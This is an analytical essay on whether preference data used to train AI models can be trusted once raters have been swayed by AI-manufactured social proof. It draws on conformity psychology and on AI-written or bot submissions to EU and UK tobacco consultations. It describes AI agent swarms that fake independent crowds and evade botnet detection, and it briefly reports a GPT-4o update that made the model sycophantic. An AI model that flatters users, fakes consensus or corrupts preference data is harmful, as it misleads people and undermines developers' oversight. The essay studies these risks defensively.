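# Learning from human preferences already shaped by AI-manufactured social proof

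## Preference data, social proof and the question they raise

Developers use preference data, meaning records of what people choose, rate or say they want, to train AI systems and to decide how those systems should behave. This relies on people recognising a good answer even when nobody can write down a rule for one. But what people prefer depends partly on what they believe others prefer, and AI can now fake the usual evidence for that belief by filling a discussion with hundreds of commenters who look like separate people and all agree. If the people supplying preference data have been reading such discussions, it is unclear how reliably the data can guide how AI should behave.

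Suppose a company pays a rater to compare two chatbot answers to the question of whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. One answer sets out the evidence on both sides, and the other concludes that it would help. For six weeks the rater has followed comment threads about basic income on a local news site. She does not know that one operator used language models to write nearly all the comments, including those of a supposed night-shift nurse and a supposed sceptic who was gradually persuaded. She picks the favourable answer, and the company stores the question, the two answers and her choice, but nothing about the threads.

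The rater is made up, but real people do this work on the same question. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI study in which about 1,000 participants from 19 countries ranked four chatbot answers to each of a series of contested prompts, including one about basic income and the US economy. Participants also rated criteria for a good answer. On basic income, they gave positive average ratings to conflicting criteria, including one for presenting arguments for and against and another for taking a clear, one-sided stance. Each prompt drew on about 17 people, so three or four participants who had read the same threads could have changed the result.

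### From one choice to a trained model

Such choices usually shape a chatbot's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much people would prefer them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds that when several raters judge the same answers, someone has to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority rule, before the reward model learns from them.

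The link between choices and scores is normally the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ turns the difference between them into the probability that a rater chooses A. Equal scores give 50 per cent. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the probability is about 73 per cent, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88 per cent. The gap can also be calculated from the raters' choices. If 60 per cent choose A, the gap is about 0.41, and if 75 per cent do, it is about 1.10. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

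The reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, estimates these scores from the text, because nobody can observe them directly. Developers tune it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The score reflects whatever the raters responded to in the answers they saw. For the rater in the example, that includes whatever made the favourable answer feel right after six weeks of reading.

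In the last step, the chatbot answers a large set of prompts, many of which no rater ever saw. The reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score is only a proxy for quality, optimising too hard for it produces answers that score well without being better. Lambert discusses this problem as over-optimisation, and developers constrain the training to limit it. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers that raters compared, so the raters' choices still drive the outcome.

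This mathematics has no term for why a rater chose A. A choice based on long experience of welfare policy counts the same as one based on the impression that everyone now agrees. For some tasks, an outside check would reveal the difference. Developers can test whether a program runs or a sum is right, and Lambert describes a separate kind of reinforcement learning for such verifiable work. Preference data matter most for tone, style and contested judgments, where no answer key exists.

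### Where the data come from

Preference data traditionally comes from paid comparisons, which companies buy from specialist vendors or collect from raters they recruit themselves. One of the largest open collections, released with *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang and colleagues call preference datasets "survey-like", and as in a survey, people can only choose among the options they are given. When the team sampled four answers at a time from existing models, most sets contained no answer that leaned towards traditional values. Recorded preferences therefore depend on the circumstances in which they are collected, even without social proof.

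Ordinary users also supply ratings, by clicking thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or choosing between two answers. These ratings can quickly change how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings. Together with other changes in the update, this signal appears to have weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

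Clicks and other behaviour are a looser kind of preference data. Developers can treat time spent on a page, a closed tab or a repeated question as a sign of what someone wants, even though nobody asked them and they may not know they are expressing a preference.

Surveys and public consultations can also influence models through written rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the rankings of roughly 1,000 people with the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. People agreed with an AI model's reading of the Spec about 80 per cent of the time, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they disagreed. In an earlier programme, the company funded outside teams to consult the public about AI. OpenAI reported that many of these teams found that opinion changed frequently, even from one day to the next. Many also displayed each statement next to the share of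 participants who supported it. This is reasonable in a deliberative exercise, but it means participants were learning what others thought while they were deciding what to say.

### Social proof and synthetic consensus

Those percentages can act as social proof, which is the apparent agreement of other people, taken as a reason to believe, choose or say something. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, who made the term well known, tested it on hotel guests. According to W. P. Carey News (2007), hotels usually asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. Cialdini tried a sign saying that most people who had stayed in the room had reused theirs, and it worked much better. Farnam Street describes another study that Cialdini cites, in which fundraisers showed people a list of neighbours who had already given to a charity. The longer the list, the more people donated.

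The sign and the list contain no argument, only a report that a number of people did something. Often it makes sense to go along. If two hundred people have looked into a question separately and nearly all have reached the same view, that is some evidence for the view, mostly because they looked into it separately. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of pooled judgments to beat those of experts, depends on the judgments being independent.

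Synthetic consensus is agreement that appears to come from many independent people but was produced by AI under common control. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, quoted in UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), calls it "the illusion that 'everyone agrees,' engineered at scale". Every statement about basic income in the rater's threads could be accurate, and she would still be badly misinformed about how many people hold the view, because one operator was behind the two hundred commenters. Similarly, if the hotel had invented the majority on its towel sign, a guest would have had no way of noticing.

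This also distinguishes social proof from persuasion in general. If a fake commenter cited a real trial of basic income, and the rater looked it up and changed her mind because of its findings, the size of the crowd had little to do with the change. In practice, she sees the arguments and the size of the crowd together, and she may not be able to say which changed her mind.

### What may lie behind the same record

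The company's file says only that a rater preferred the favourable answer. Several quite different things could have put that line there.

Someone who wants to shift a company's preference data can submit AI-generated answers directly instead of persuading people. A synthetic respondent is an AI-generated answer counted as a person's, which is a form of fraud. A company that believes it has heard from 1,000 people may have heard from only 900. The other 100 answers could be very hard to detect, but any that are found should clearly be deleted, since this removes no real person's opinion. Developers also openly use AI-generated comparisons as a cheaper substitute for human ones. Those are not synthetic respondents, because nobody counts them as answers from people.

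A real rater may also choose an answer she does not favour. She may prefer the balanced answer but pick the other because she thinks people expect it. Psychologists call this compliance, a change in what a person says without a change in what they favour. Classic experiments on conformity show people doing this in front of a group. A rater alone at a screen has less reason to comply, but her job can give her one. Coyne notes that developers often check raters by measuring how much they agree with one another, and that developers must decide whether to drop people who give too many unexpected answers. A rater who fears losing the work therefore has a reason to give the majority's answer, and she judges what the majority thinks from the threads.

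Compliance is a measurement problem, because the rater has a preference that the recorded answer doesn't reflect. A better method might get closer to it, perhaps by guaranteeing privacy or by no longer tying work to agreement. Something similar applies when the instructions ask directly about other people. Coyne's examples of rating questions include whether "most people would find this offensive". A rater who has spent weeks among invented people can answer that honestly and still be wrong, though in principle a good poll could correct her estimate.

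The remaining possibility is that she has come to favour basic income and therefore the answer that supports it. She would say so in private, and she still says so months after the threads have ended. Psychologists call this conversion. The company now has an accurate record of what she prefers, and correcting her answer would replace her view with one she does not hold. But if the operator had decided to campaign against basic income, she might now hold the opposite view just as sincerely, in which case the operator has chosen her answer without altering the data.

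Conversion raises the question of whether her preference has authority, meaning whether it gives developers a reason to build the system her way. Coyne uses "authority" in roughly this sense, for a person's standing to give others somewhat binding reasons even when they disagree, a standing that doesn't come from the person being likely to be right. The formal theory behind preference learning doesn't help answer this question. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, describes how to pursue preferences consistently but doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable in the first place.

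Every preference has a social history. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, gather evidence from psychology, economics and sociology that people form their preferences through the tools they use, the company they keep and even the wording of the questions they answer. If outside influence were enough to disqualify a preference, very little preference data would survive. Synthetic consensus does have a particular defect, which is that the rater treated a false headcount as evidence. But people often misjudge what their neighbours think without AI, and nobody discards their answers for it. The defect is a good reason to examine her preference more closely, but it does not by itself show that the preference should not count.

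Exposure to synthetic consensus before answering also doesn't establish that a rater's preference changed, since she might have picked the favourable answer anyway. Her preference was influenced only if it would have been different without the exposure, and the file doesn't record what she would have chosen without it.

### The question and the proposed remedies

Most alignment methods do not address this problem because they take preferences as given. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) identifies two ways this happens. Either developers adopt a fixed set of values as the target, or a personalised assistant targets whatever it currently infers about its user. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, matching a system to one person's preferences assumes that those preferences are static, complete, independent of context and asocial. Synthetic consensus is most relevant to the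 last assumption.

The central question is whether preference data can still serve as an alignment target when some of the people who supplied it have been exposed to synthetic consensus and, if it can, whose preferences a system should learn from and in what form. Proposed remedies fall into three groups. Idealising aims at what people would prefer under better conditions, such as full information or careful reflection. Filtering excludes responses that someone judges too heavily influenced. Discounting keeps those responses but corrects them or gives them less weight.

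Filtering works well against synthetic respondents, and discounting is clearly useful against compliance, because the person still has a true preference to correct towards. Conversion is harder for all these methods to handle, because the developer would be excluding, shrinking or replacing an answer that a real person means.

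## How other people's apparent opinions change what we say and want

Psychologists have studied the difference between compliance and conversion since the 1950s, usually by faking other people's opinions. They hired actors, used lights that seemed to show other people's answers, or invented an average rating and attributed it to other students. The situation of a rater who has read invented comment threads is therefore fairly well studied, although most of these experiments exposed people to the fake opinions for minutes rather than weeks.

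### Asch's line experiments

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the work that made the subject famous. A male college student sat in a classroom with about seven others, who were working for Asch. The experimenter showed them a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. Everyone answered aloud in turn, and the student answered second to last, so he heard nearly all the others first. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all named the same wrong line, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches.

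The task was easy. When 37 students did it alone, they made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. The 123 students who faced a unanimous group gave wrong answers in an average of 36.8 per cent of the 12 critical rounds. Of these students, 29 never gave a wrong answer in those rounds, while six did so every time.

Later papers give different figures for this rate. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) rounds it to 37 per cent, while *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) gives about 32 per cent, taken from a report Asch published in 1951. Another common figure, about 75 per cent, is the share of people who gave in at least once, not the share of answers in which they gave in.

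Asch then varied the set-up, and described several of the variations in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955).

| What the student faced | Wrong answers in critical rounds |
|---|---|
| Nobody else's answers | under 1% |
| One opponent | 3.6% |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
| Fifteen opponents | 31.2% |
| A unanimous group, with one truthful ally for the student | about a quarter of the rate without the ally |
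| A group plus one dissenter who was even more wrong | 9% |
| A unanimous group, with the student answering in writing | 12.5% |

Increasing the number of opponents from three to fifteen made no clear difference to the student's errors, but a single dissenter greatly reduced them, even when the dissenter's own answer was worse than the group's. When an ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, the student's errors jumped to roughly the level of someone who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left for an appointment with the dean. The operator in the basic income example used something like the first method by having a supposed sceptic gradually come to agree with the others.

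Asch came closest to testing private opinion when he had each student write his answers down while the rest of the group still spoke aloud. The error rate fell by about two thirds, which suggests that much of the original effect depended on having to disagree out loud. The estimate is rough because only 14 students took part, and all but one assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's. Asch wrote that these judgments "were not private in the full sense".

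He also interviewed the students afterwards. Some who had gone along with the group had quickly decided that it was right and they were wrong. Others didn't want to spoil the experimenter's results, and some thought the disagreement showed a defect in themselves that they had to hide. A few of those who held out had come to believe the majority was correct but thought they had a duty to report what they saw. So both right and wrong answers could differ from what a student believed.

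### Reasons for following and depth of change

Asch's students had at least two reasons to follow the group. Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate them in their 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence means taking what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence means conforming to what others expect, for instance to avoid ridicule. The two usually occur together, but someone can learn from an opponent they have no wish to please, or agree aloud with friends they think are mistaken.

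Deutsch and Gerard ran Asch's task with 101 students at New York University. Each student made 24 critical judgments alongside three other apparent participants. Some students sat face to face with the others. Some sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while an accomplice controlled panel lights that seemed to show the other people's choices. A third group had the same partitions and lights, but the experimenters told them they were a team and that the five most accurate teams would win theatre tickets.

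Students made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group when face to face and 5.92 behind the partitions, a drop of about a sixth. Hiding students from one another should have removed nearly all of these errors if normative influence were the only cause. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that students were also treating the others' answers as information. However, some students had not realised that their answers were anonymous, so part of the remaining influence may still have been normative.

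Students in teams made 12.47 errors on average, about twice as many as the other students behind partitions, even though the prize was for accuracy. Seven of the 15 students in teams mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, while none of the comparable students outside a team did. A sense of membership was enough to put strong pressure on people who couldn't see or talk to each other.

In another variation, students behind the partitions wrote down their own answer before seeing the lights, and errors fell from 5.92 to 1.37. When they wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after each round, so nobody else could read it, errors still fell to 3.90. Asking people before they see what others think should therefore protect their answers quite well, but it helps little if a rater saw other people's apparent opinions weeks before the company hired her.

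People's reasons for following others do not determine how deeply their own views change. *Compliance, Identification, and Internalization* (Kelman, 1958) describes three depths of change. In compliance, people agree while someone with power over them can observe the answer. In identification, they agree because the view belongs to a relationship or group that matters to them, and agreement lasts as long as the attachment does. In internalisation, the view fits with what they already value, and they keep it without further support from the source. Kelman tested this by playing students a recorded talk and varying who the speaker was said to be. Students agreed with a speaker who controlled funding mainly when they thought he would see their answers, while agreement with an expert also persisted in private and after a delay.

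Identification falls somewhere between compliance and conversion. A rater might favour basic income because she believes people in her town do, then stop favouring it when she learns that they don't. Her original view would have been sincere, but it would have depended on a false belief about her neighbours.

The psychologist Serge Moscovici proposed that majorities and minorities tend to cause different kinds of change. People who face a majority compare themselves with the group and try to end the discomfort of standing out, which produces compliance. When a small group never wavers, they try to work out what it has seen, which can produce conversion. In a 1969 experiment by Moscovici and colleagues, two people in a group of six consistently called blue slides green, and the other four called them green about 8 per cent of the time. Taken strictly, the theory predicts that a huge fake majority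 would mostly change what people say, and that a few stubborn fake dissenters would do more to change what they think. But experimenters have also produced lasting private changes with invented averages, so the division is not that sharp.

### Informational cascades

Informational influence can mislead a whole population even if everyone in it reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how. In an informational cascade, people have such good reason to follow earlier choices that they ignore their own evidence, so their choices give later people no new information.

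Suppose one of two options, A or B, is better, and at the start each is equally likely to be the better one. People choose in turn. Each person has a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time, and can see earlier choices but not earlier hints. If the evidence is evenly balanced, people go with their own hint.

1. Ana's hint favours A, so she chooses A. Everyone can tell what her hint was.
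2. Ben's hint also favours A, and he chooses A. If it had favoured B, the two hints would have cancelled out and he would have chosen B, so his choice also reveals his hint.
3. Carla's hint favours B. She now has two hints for A and one for B, which makes the odds in favour of A (0.7/0.3)² × (0.3/0.7), or about 2.33 to 1. That is a 70 per cent chance that A is better, so she chooses A.
4. Dev realises that Carla would have chosen A whatever her hint was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the position she was in, and he chooses A as well. So does everyone after him.

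The first two people both get misleading hints 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both get correct ones 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Otherwise their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The crowd therefore settles on the wrong option about 16 per cent of the time (0.09/(0.09 + 0.49)). If 101 people had voted on their own hints without seeing each other's choices, the majority would have been wrong less than 0.01 per cent of the time.

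The agreement is based on only two hints, however many people join it. Someone who wanted to manufacture the agreement would need to fake only Ana and Ben. Carla, Dev and the thousand people after them would be real, so an investigator who checked their identities would find nothing wrong.

Cascades are also fragile for the same reason. If Carla's hint had been right 90 per cent of the time, it would have outweighed the two earlier ones, with odds of 9 to about 5.4, and she would have chosen B. People choosing after her who knew how reliable her hint was could then have learned from her choice.

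### Tastes, votes and political opinions

Cascades and tests with lines both need a right answer, but preference data often concern questions that have none. Psychologists before Asch had changed people's stated tastes by telling them what experts or large groups of their peers preferred, and had often made this agreement up. Others raised or lowered people's opinion of a literary passage by attributing it to different authors. Asch distrusted these results because they came so easily. He suspected that "the experimental victories" were "scored only on paper" because the subjects were giving the answers they thought good subjects should give.

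Later experiments on taste involved choices with more at stake than a mark on a form. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built Music Lab, a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

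Which songs became hits varied across the eight worlds, even though all had the same songs and started with no downloads, so taste alone didn't decide success. Popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular ones less so, than among people who chose without seeing the counts. Both effects were stronger when the site ranked songs by downloads. Quality still mattered, in that the songs people liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly and those they liked least rarely did well. But one song in the middle of the independent ranking came first in one world and 40th in another.

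Those download counts were accurate, but in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts falsified the counts in an experiment with 12,207 participants. After a chart had formed, they inverted it in some worlds, giving the most popular song the count of the least popular one, and so on through the list. For most songs, the false popularity became real as new visitors downloaded the songs that appeared to be doing well, though the best songs recovered in the long run. People also downloaded fewer songs overall in the inverted worlds, which suggests that the false chart led many of them to songs they didn't much like.

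A later analysis, *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme and colleagues, 2012), helps explain this. It separated the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it, and found that download counts affected only the first. People sampled what seemed popular and then judged it more or less for themselves. A fake crowd has little chance to influence a rater this way when she compares two chatbot answers, because she has both in front of her. But it may have done so earlier, by determining which arguments about basic income she came across.

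Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, studied votes, which look more like the thumbs-up data that AI companies collect. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments on a social news site a single fake up-vote or down-vote as soon as the comment appeared. The first person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32 per cent more likely to vote it up, and its final score was on average 25 per cent higher. Fake down-votes also attracted more down-votes, but other users offset these with up-votes, and the final scores did not change significantly. The effect of the fake up-votes varied by subject, appearing in comments on politics, for example, but not in those on economics.

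People also shift the political opinions they state aloud towards those they hear from others. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, put students at the University of Bern in a room with five confederates, who gave scripted yes-or-no answers to five political questions. When the confederates said yes to giving trade unions more power, 72 per cent of the students also said yes. When the confederates said no, 29 per cent of the students said yes. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

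This gap measures something different from Asch's error rate, although Franzen and Mader compare the two. No students answered the political questions alone, so the 38 points are the difference between answers given under pressure towards yes and answers given under pressure towards no. On average, a group moved answers by about half that, 19 points, from what they would have been without it. The questions were also mild and general, and Franzen and Mader point out that the students may rarely have thought about them.

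### Preference falsification

The students in Bern may have changed their minds, or they may have kept their views to themselves. The economist Timur Kuran calls the latter "preference falsification", misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. It is a form of compliance, but Kuran was mainly interested in what happens when a large part of a society does it at once. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that people deciding what to say weigh the outcome they want, the reputation they will get for saying so, and the discomfort of lying. If enough of them hide the same view, each concludes that hardly anyone else holds it, which gives them all a reason to keep hiding it.

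Kuran had earlier used a small example to show how such a situation can collapse. Ten people privately dislike their government. One always says so, and the others will speak only if enough of the group already does. Two of them need to see 20 per cent speaking, and the other seven need 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. At first only one person speaks, which is 10 per cent of the group, so nobody joins. But if one of the two people waiting for 20 per cent becomes slightly braver and will speak at 10, she brings the total to 20 per cent. The next person then speaks, and each new speaker prompts another until nine of the ten are openly opposed. An outsider would see opinion swing from 10 to 90 per cent, although hardly anyone's view of the government had changed.

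A fake crowd could have the same effect by making it look as if 20 per cent had already spoken out, which would lead real people to answer more honestly. So the answer someone would have given without seeing the fake crowd isn't necessarily closer to their underlying preference than the one they gave after seeing it. Which answer is closer depends on what kind of pressure they were already under.

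Kuran also thinks that long-lasting preference falsification eventually changes what people privately want. When nobody argues for a view in public, people who are still forming their opinions never hear the case for it, so the next generation can come to sincerely hold opinions that the previous one only pretended to hold.

### Whether the change lasts

To find out whether people's private tastes change, researchers often have participants rate something, show them what a group supposedly thought, and ask again later when the group is no longer there. *Social Norms Shift Preferences for Healthy and Unhealthy Foods* (Templeton, Stanton and Zaki, 2016) used this method with 120 Stanford students and pictures of food. After each rating, some students saw an invented average, supposedly from 200 other students. These averages consistently favoured healthy foods for some of them and unhealthy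 foods for the rest. A control group saw no averages.

Students who saw the healthy averages rated unhealthy foods at 3.91 on an eight-point scale, against 4.68 in the control group. Ten minutes later, with no averages on display, the ratings were 3.90 and 4.63, and the groups still differed three days later. But the invented averages only lowered ratings. Neither group that saw them rated the foods its supposed peers liked significantly higher than the control group did. When Templeton and colleagues offered the students M&Ms on the way out, all three groups took about the same amount.

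The influence of a single brief exposure to other people's opinions may not last much longer than three days. In *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (2014), participants rated the attractiveness of faces and then learned what a peer group had said. They rated the faces again after one, three or seven days or three months, and the group's influence lasted no more than three days. *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money* reports that choices about risking lives still followed a group's norm after three days. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* found a one-day effect on ratings of faces, though only when the other children had rated a face higher.

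After delays this long, the change can't be only a reaction to people in the room, but the delays are still too short to show a settled new preference. Persistence is imperfect evidence of conversion, because participants may remember their earlier answer and want to be consistent, or may still be trying to give the answer they think the experimenter wants, as Asch suspected of the early studies of taste. These experiments also don't show what six weeks of daily exposure would do, since repetition could strengthen the effect or people could get used to it.

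A more demanding test is to tell people afterwards that the crowd's answers were not real. *Social Conformity in Autism* did this with a procedure that Edelson and colleagues had introduced. Participants take a memory test while seeing what others supposedly answered, then learn that those answers were random and take the test again. In the original experiment, published in 2011, people repeated about 40 per cent of the errors they had made under the group's influence. They corrected the rest, so much of the conformity had been either compliance or provisional trust in the others. But where the errors persisted, the fake answers seem to have altered the memory itself. Tastes may behave differently, since there is no original event to remember.

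The evidence on political views is thinner. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) cites an experiment by Levitan and Verhulst in which people changed their attitudes after meeting a group that unanimously opposed them, and the change lasted. In Mallinson and Hatemi's study of 58 people, 38 per cent of those who had a face-to-face discussion changed their opinion on a local issue, compared with 8 per cent of those who only read information against their view. But people in a discussion hear arguments as well as learning what others think, so the result doesn't isolate social proof.

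### How far people really conform

People do not believe everything a crowd tells them. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, has pointed out that 63.2 per cent of the critical answers in Asch's main experiment went against the majority, which can equally be read as a demonstration of independence. Asch largely agreed, and wrote that what the students could see for themselves influenced their answers more than the group did.

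Replications mostly find the effect again, at a similar or somewhat lower level. Franzen and Mader cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Bond and Smith, in which 44 close replications had an average error rate of 25 per cent. In their own replication the rate was 33 per cent, and it fell to 25 per cent when they paid students one Swiss franc for each correct answer. The payment was small, and a larger one might have reduced errors further.

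Paying people for correct answers sometimes makes them conform more. According to Franzen and Mader, an experiment by Baron and colleagues found that rewards for accuracy reduced conformity on easy tasks and increased it on hard ones. Bhanot and Williamson showed online participants the most popular answers to trivia questions and randomly varied the reward for being right on each question. Offering money made people more likely to choose the popular answer. This makes sense if people use the crowd's answers as evidence, because a reward for accuracy then gives them more reason to follow the crowd when they don't know the answer and to ignore it when they can see the answer for themselves.

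People may follow others less than they should. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 laboratory experiments on games like the cascade example. On average, players went against their own hint only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right, although they should have done so whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right. Many lost money by sticking with their own hint too often.

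People are also more likely to go along with a crowd whose members seem to belong to their own group. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Abrams and colleagues in which people conformed to wrong answers 58 per cent of the time when the answers came from members of their own group, and 8 per cent when they came from outsiders. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina that also found more conformity when the majority came from the participant's own group. An operator who invents a night-shift nurse and other plausible locals for a town's news site is therefore creating the kind of crowd that residents are more likely to follow.

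## AI-made agreement and whether people follow it

One operator can now run a crowd of a few hundred invented local residents, such as a night-shift nurse or a persuaded sceptic, because language models can do nearly all of the work. This used to take a team of people to write every comment, keep track of what each character had said and answer the real residents who replied.

### What AI changes about fake crowds

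Schroeder and colleagues call a crowd of this kind a malicious AI swarm. It consists of many AI agents, which are programs that can plan and act over many steps. Each agent has its own persona and its own memory of earlier conversations, but they all serve one operator's goal. Older botnets were networks of automated accounts that mostly repeated one script.

Investigators could spot botnets fairly easily by looking for accounts that behaved too similarly for coincidence. But AI agents can write in different styles, post at different hours and disagree about details. They can also pick up a community's slang, adjust their messages to the replies they get, and stay active for months. Readers also recognize a campaign by its repetition, so two hundred differently written comments supporting one view look like the work of two hundred people who each reached it for their own reasons.

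A swarm could therefore recreate many of the conditions that made people conform in the older experiments, but people may not follow the agreement it manufactures. Schroeder and colleagues, writing in January 2026, mostly forecast what swarms could do and do not measure what they have done. They also warn that fabricated discussions can end up in the text developers use to train new models, which would affect a model without changing any person's preferences.

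### Fake answers in two public consultations

The best documented cases come from government consultations, not from AI companies' preference data. But a consultation also records what people say they want, and officials who find suspicious responses face much the same problem as a company that finds them in its data.

In 2026 the European Commission asked the public about its plans to revise EU rules on tobacco products and their advertising. It received more than 80,000 responses in a month, although 97 per cent of such consultations attract fewer than 1,000. The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the journalism platform Pointer checked over 65,000 of them, from 15 countries, with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company's* (NL Times, 2026) reports that they concluded AI had very probably written 35 per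 cent of the checked responses in full. Among the 786 Dutch responses, the figure was 71 per cent.

The investigators traced most of these Dutch responses to "Your Voice Your Choice", an online tool from the tobacco company Philip Morris International. Posters in tobacco shops and the website for IQOS, the company's heated-tobacco brand, directed people to it. Users answered questions about their smoking and their views on policy, and the tool turned the answers into a first-person statement for the Commission. Eleven of the 12 "important aspects" users could select produced arguments against stricter rules. In automated tests, the statements often included arguments the user had not selected, such as the claim that stricter rules could backfire. The investigators linked 370 responses to the tool with high confidence, and only six supported tighter regulation.

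Philip Morris denies steering anyone. *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) quotes the company's reply that users had full control and could edit the text, decide what to leave out and choose whether to send it. While the consultation was still open, Massimo Andolina, the company's president for Europe, had argued that calling such a tool "manipulative" amounts to questioning the right of a legitimate part of the debate to be heard (Eunews, 2026).

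The company has a point, because real people opened the tool and sent the responses, so these were not synthetic respondents in the simplest sense. But the people had not written their reasons independently, and some may not have agreed with them. A count of how many users opposed the rules could be fairly accurate even if Philip Morris supplied nearly all the arguments. Rik Joosen, an expert on EU lobbying at Leiden University, told the investigators that the tool had got citizens to take part, "but not with their fully own, genuine, and unsteered voice".

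The six supporters out of 370 are weak evidence of steering, since a poster in a tobacco shop mostly reaches people who already have reason to oppose tobacco rules. The added arguments are better evidence, because they departed from what the user had chosen. Neither finding shows that the tool changed anyone's mind. The investigators analysed the texts and the software, but testing for influence would also require data on what users thought before they scanned the code.

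It is also unclear how far the Dutch findings apply elsewhere. A detector can suggest that AI wrote a response, but not whether it came from a company's campaign or from someone who asked a chatbot for help. Even in the Netherlands, estimates of how many responses came from the tool range from the 370 high-confidence cases to more than 700, the figure in DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*. Other companies may have done something similar. *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (Synhaeve, 2026), a motion proposed in the Dutch parliament, stated that British American Tobacco used a comparable tool. The Commission said it would take AI campaigns into account when weighing the responses. In August the Dutch advertising watchdog reprimanded Philip Morris for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising (Comiteau, 2026, *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against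 EU tobacco rules*), which doesn't settle whether the responses were genuine.

The British case is closer to plain fraud. In October 2023 the UK health department consulted the public on creating a "smokefree generation" and on vaping by young people. Three years later, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of the responses in the journal *Tobacco Control*. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives the main figures. The department received 118,756 responses and identified 90,835 of them, or 76 per cent, as coming from bots. All but two of these answered exactly three questions, and over 99.9 per cent of that group opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted the bot responses, more than three quarters of all responses would have opposed the restrictions, regardless of the other 27,921. The department excluded the bot responses, and the ban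 on disposable vapes went ahead.

Several news reports attributed the flagged responses to AI bots, but the responses contained only multiple-choice answers, which a simple script can fill in without any AI. Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification or find out who sent the responses. Some may have come from real people, since a campaign page that filled in the form for its supporters could have left a similar pattern. If the department was right, a huge number of answers were fake, but there is no evidence that they influenced anyone.

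*AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (Sarwar, 2026) quotes researchers who described a case as the "first documented instance" of large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation. They may be wrong, because the Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products* reports that the group Regulator Watch claimed a single bot sent the US Food and Drug Administration 255,000 comments opposing vaping in four days.

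The two consultations justify different decisions about what to remove from a dataset. Deleting the flagged British responses probably removed few or no real opinions, but deleting the Dutch ones would have discarded the views of hundreds of people who had chosen to take part.

### How many AI voices it takes

Neither consultation shows whether a crowd of AI voices can change what a reader wants. Researchers have begun to test this in the laboratory by adapting older conformity experiments, replacing Asch's confederates with AI agents.

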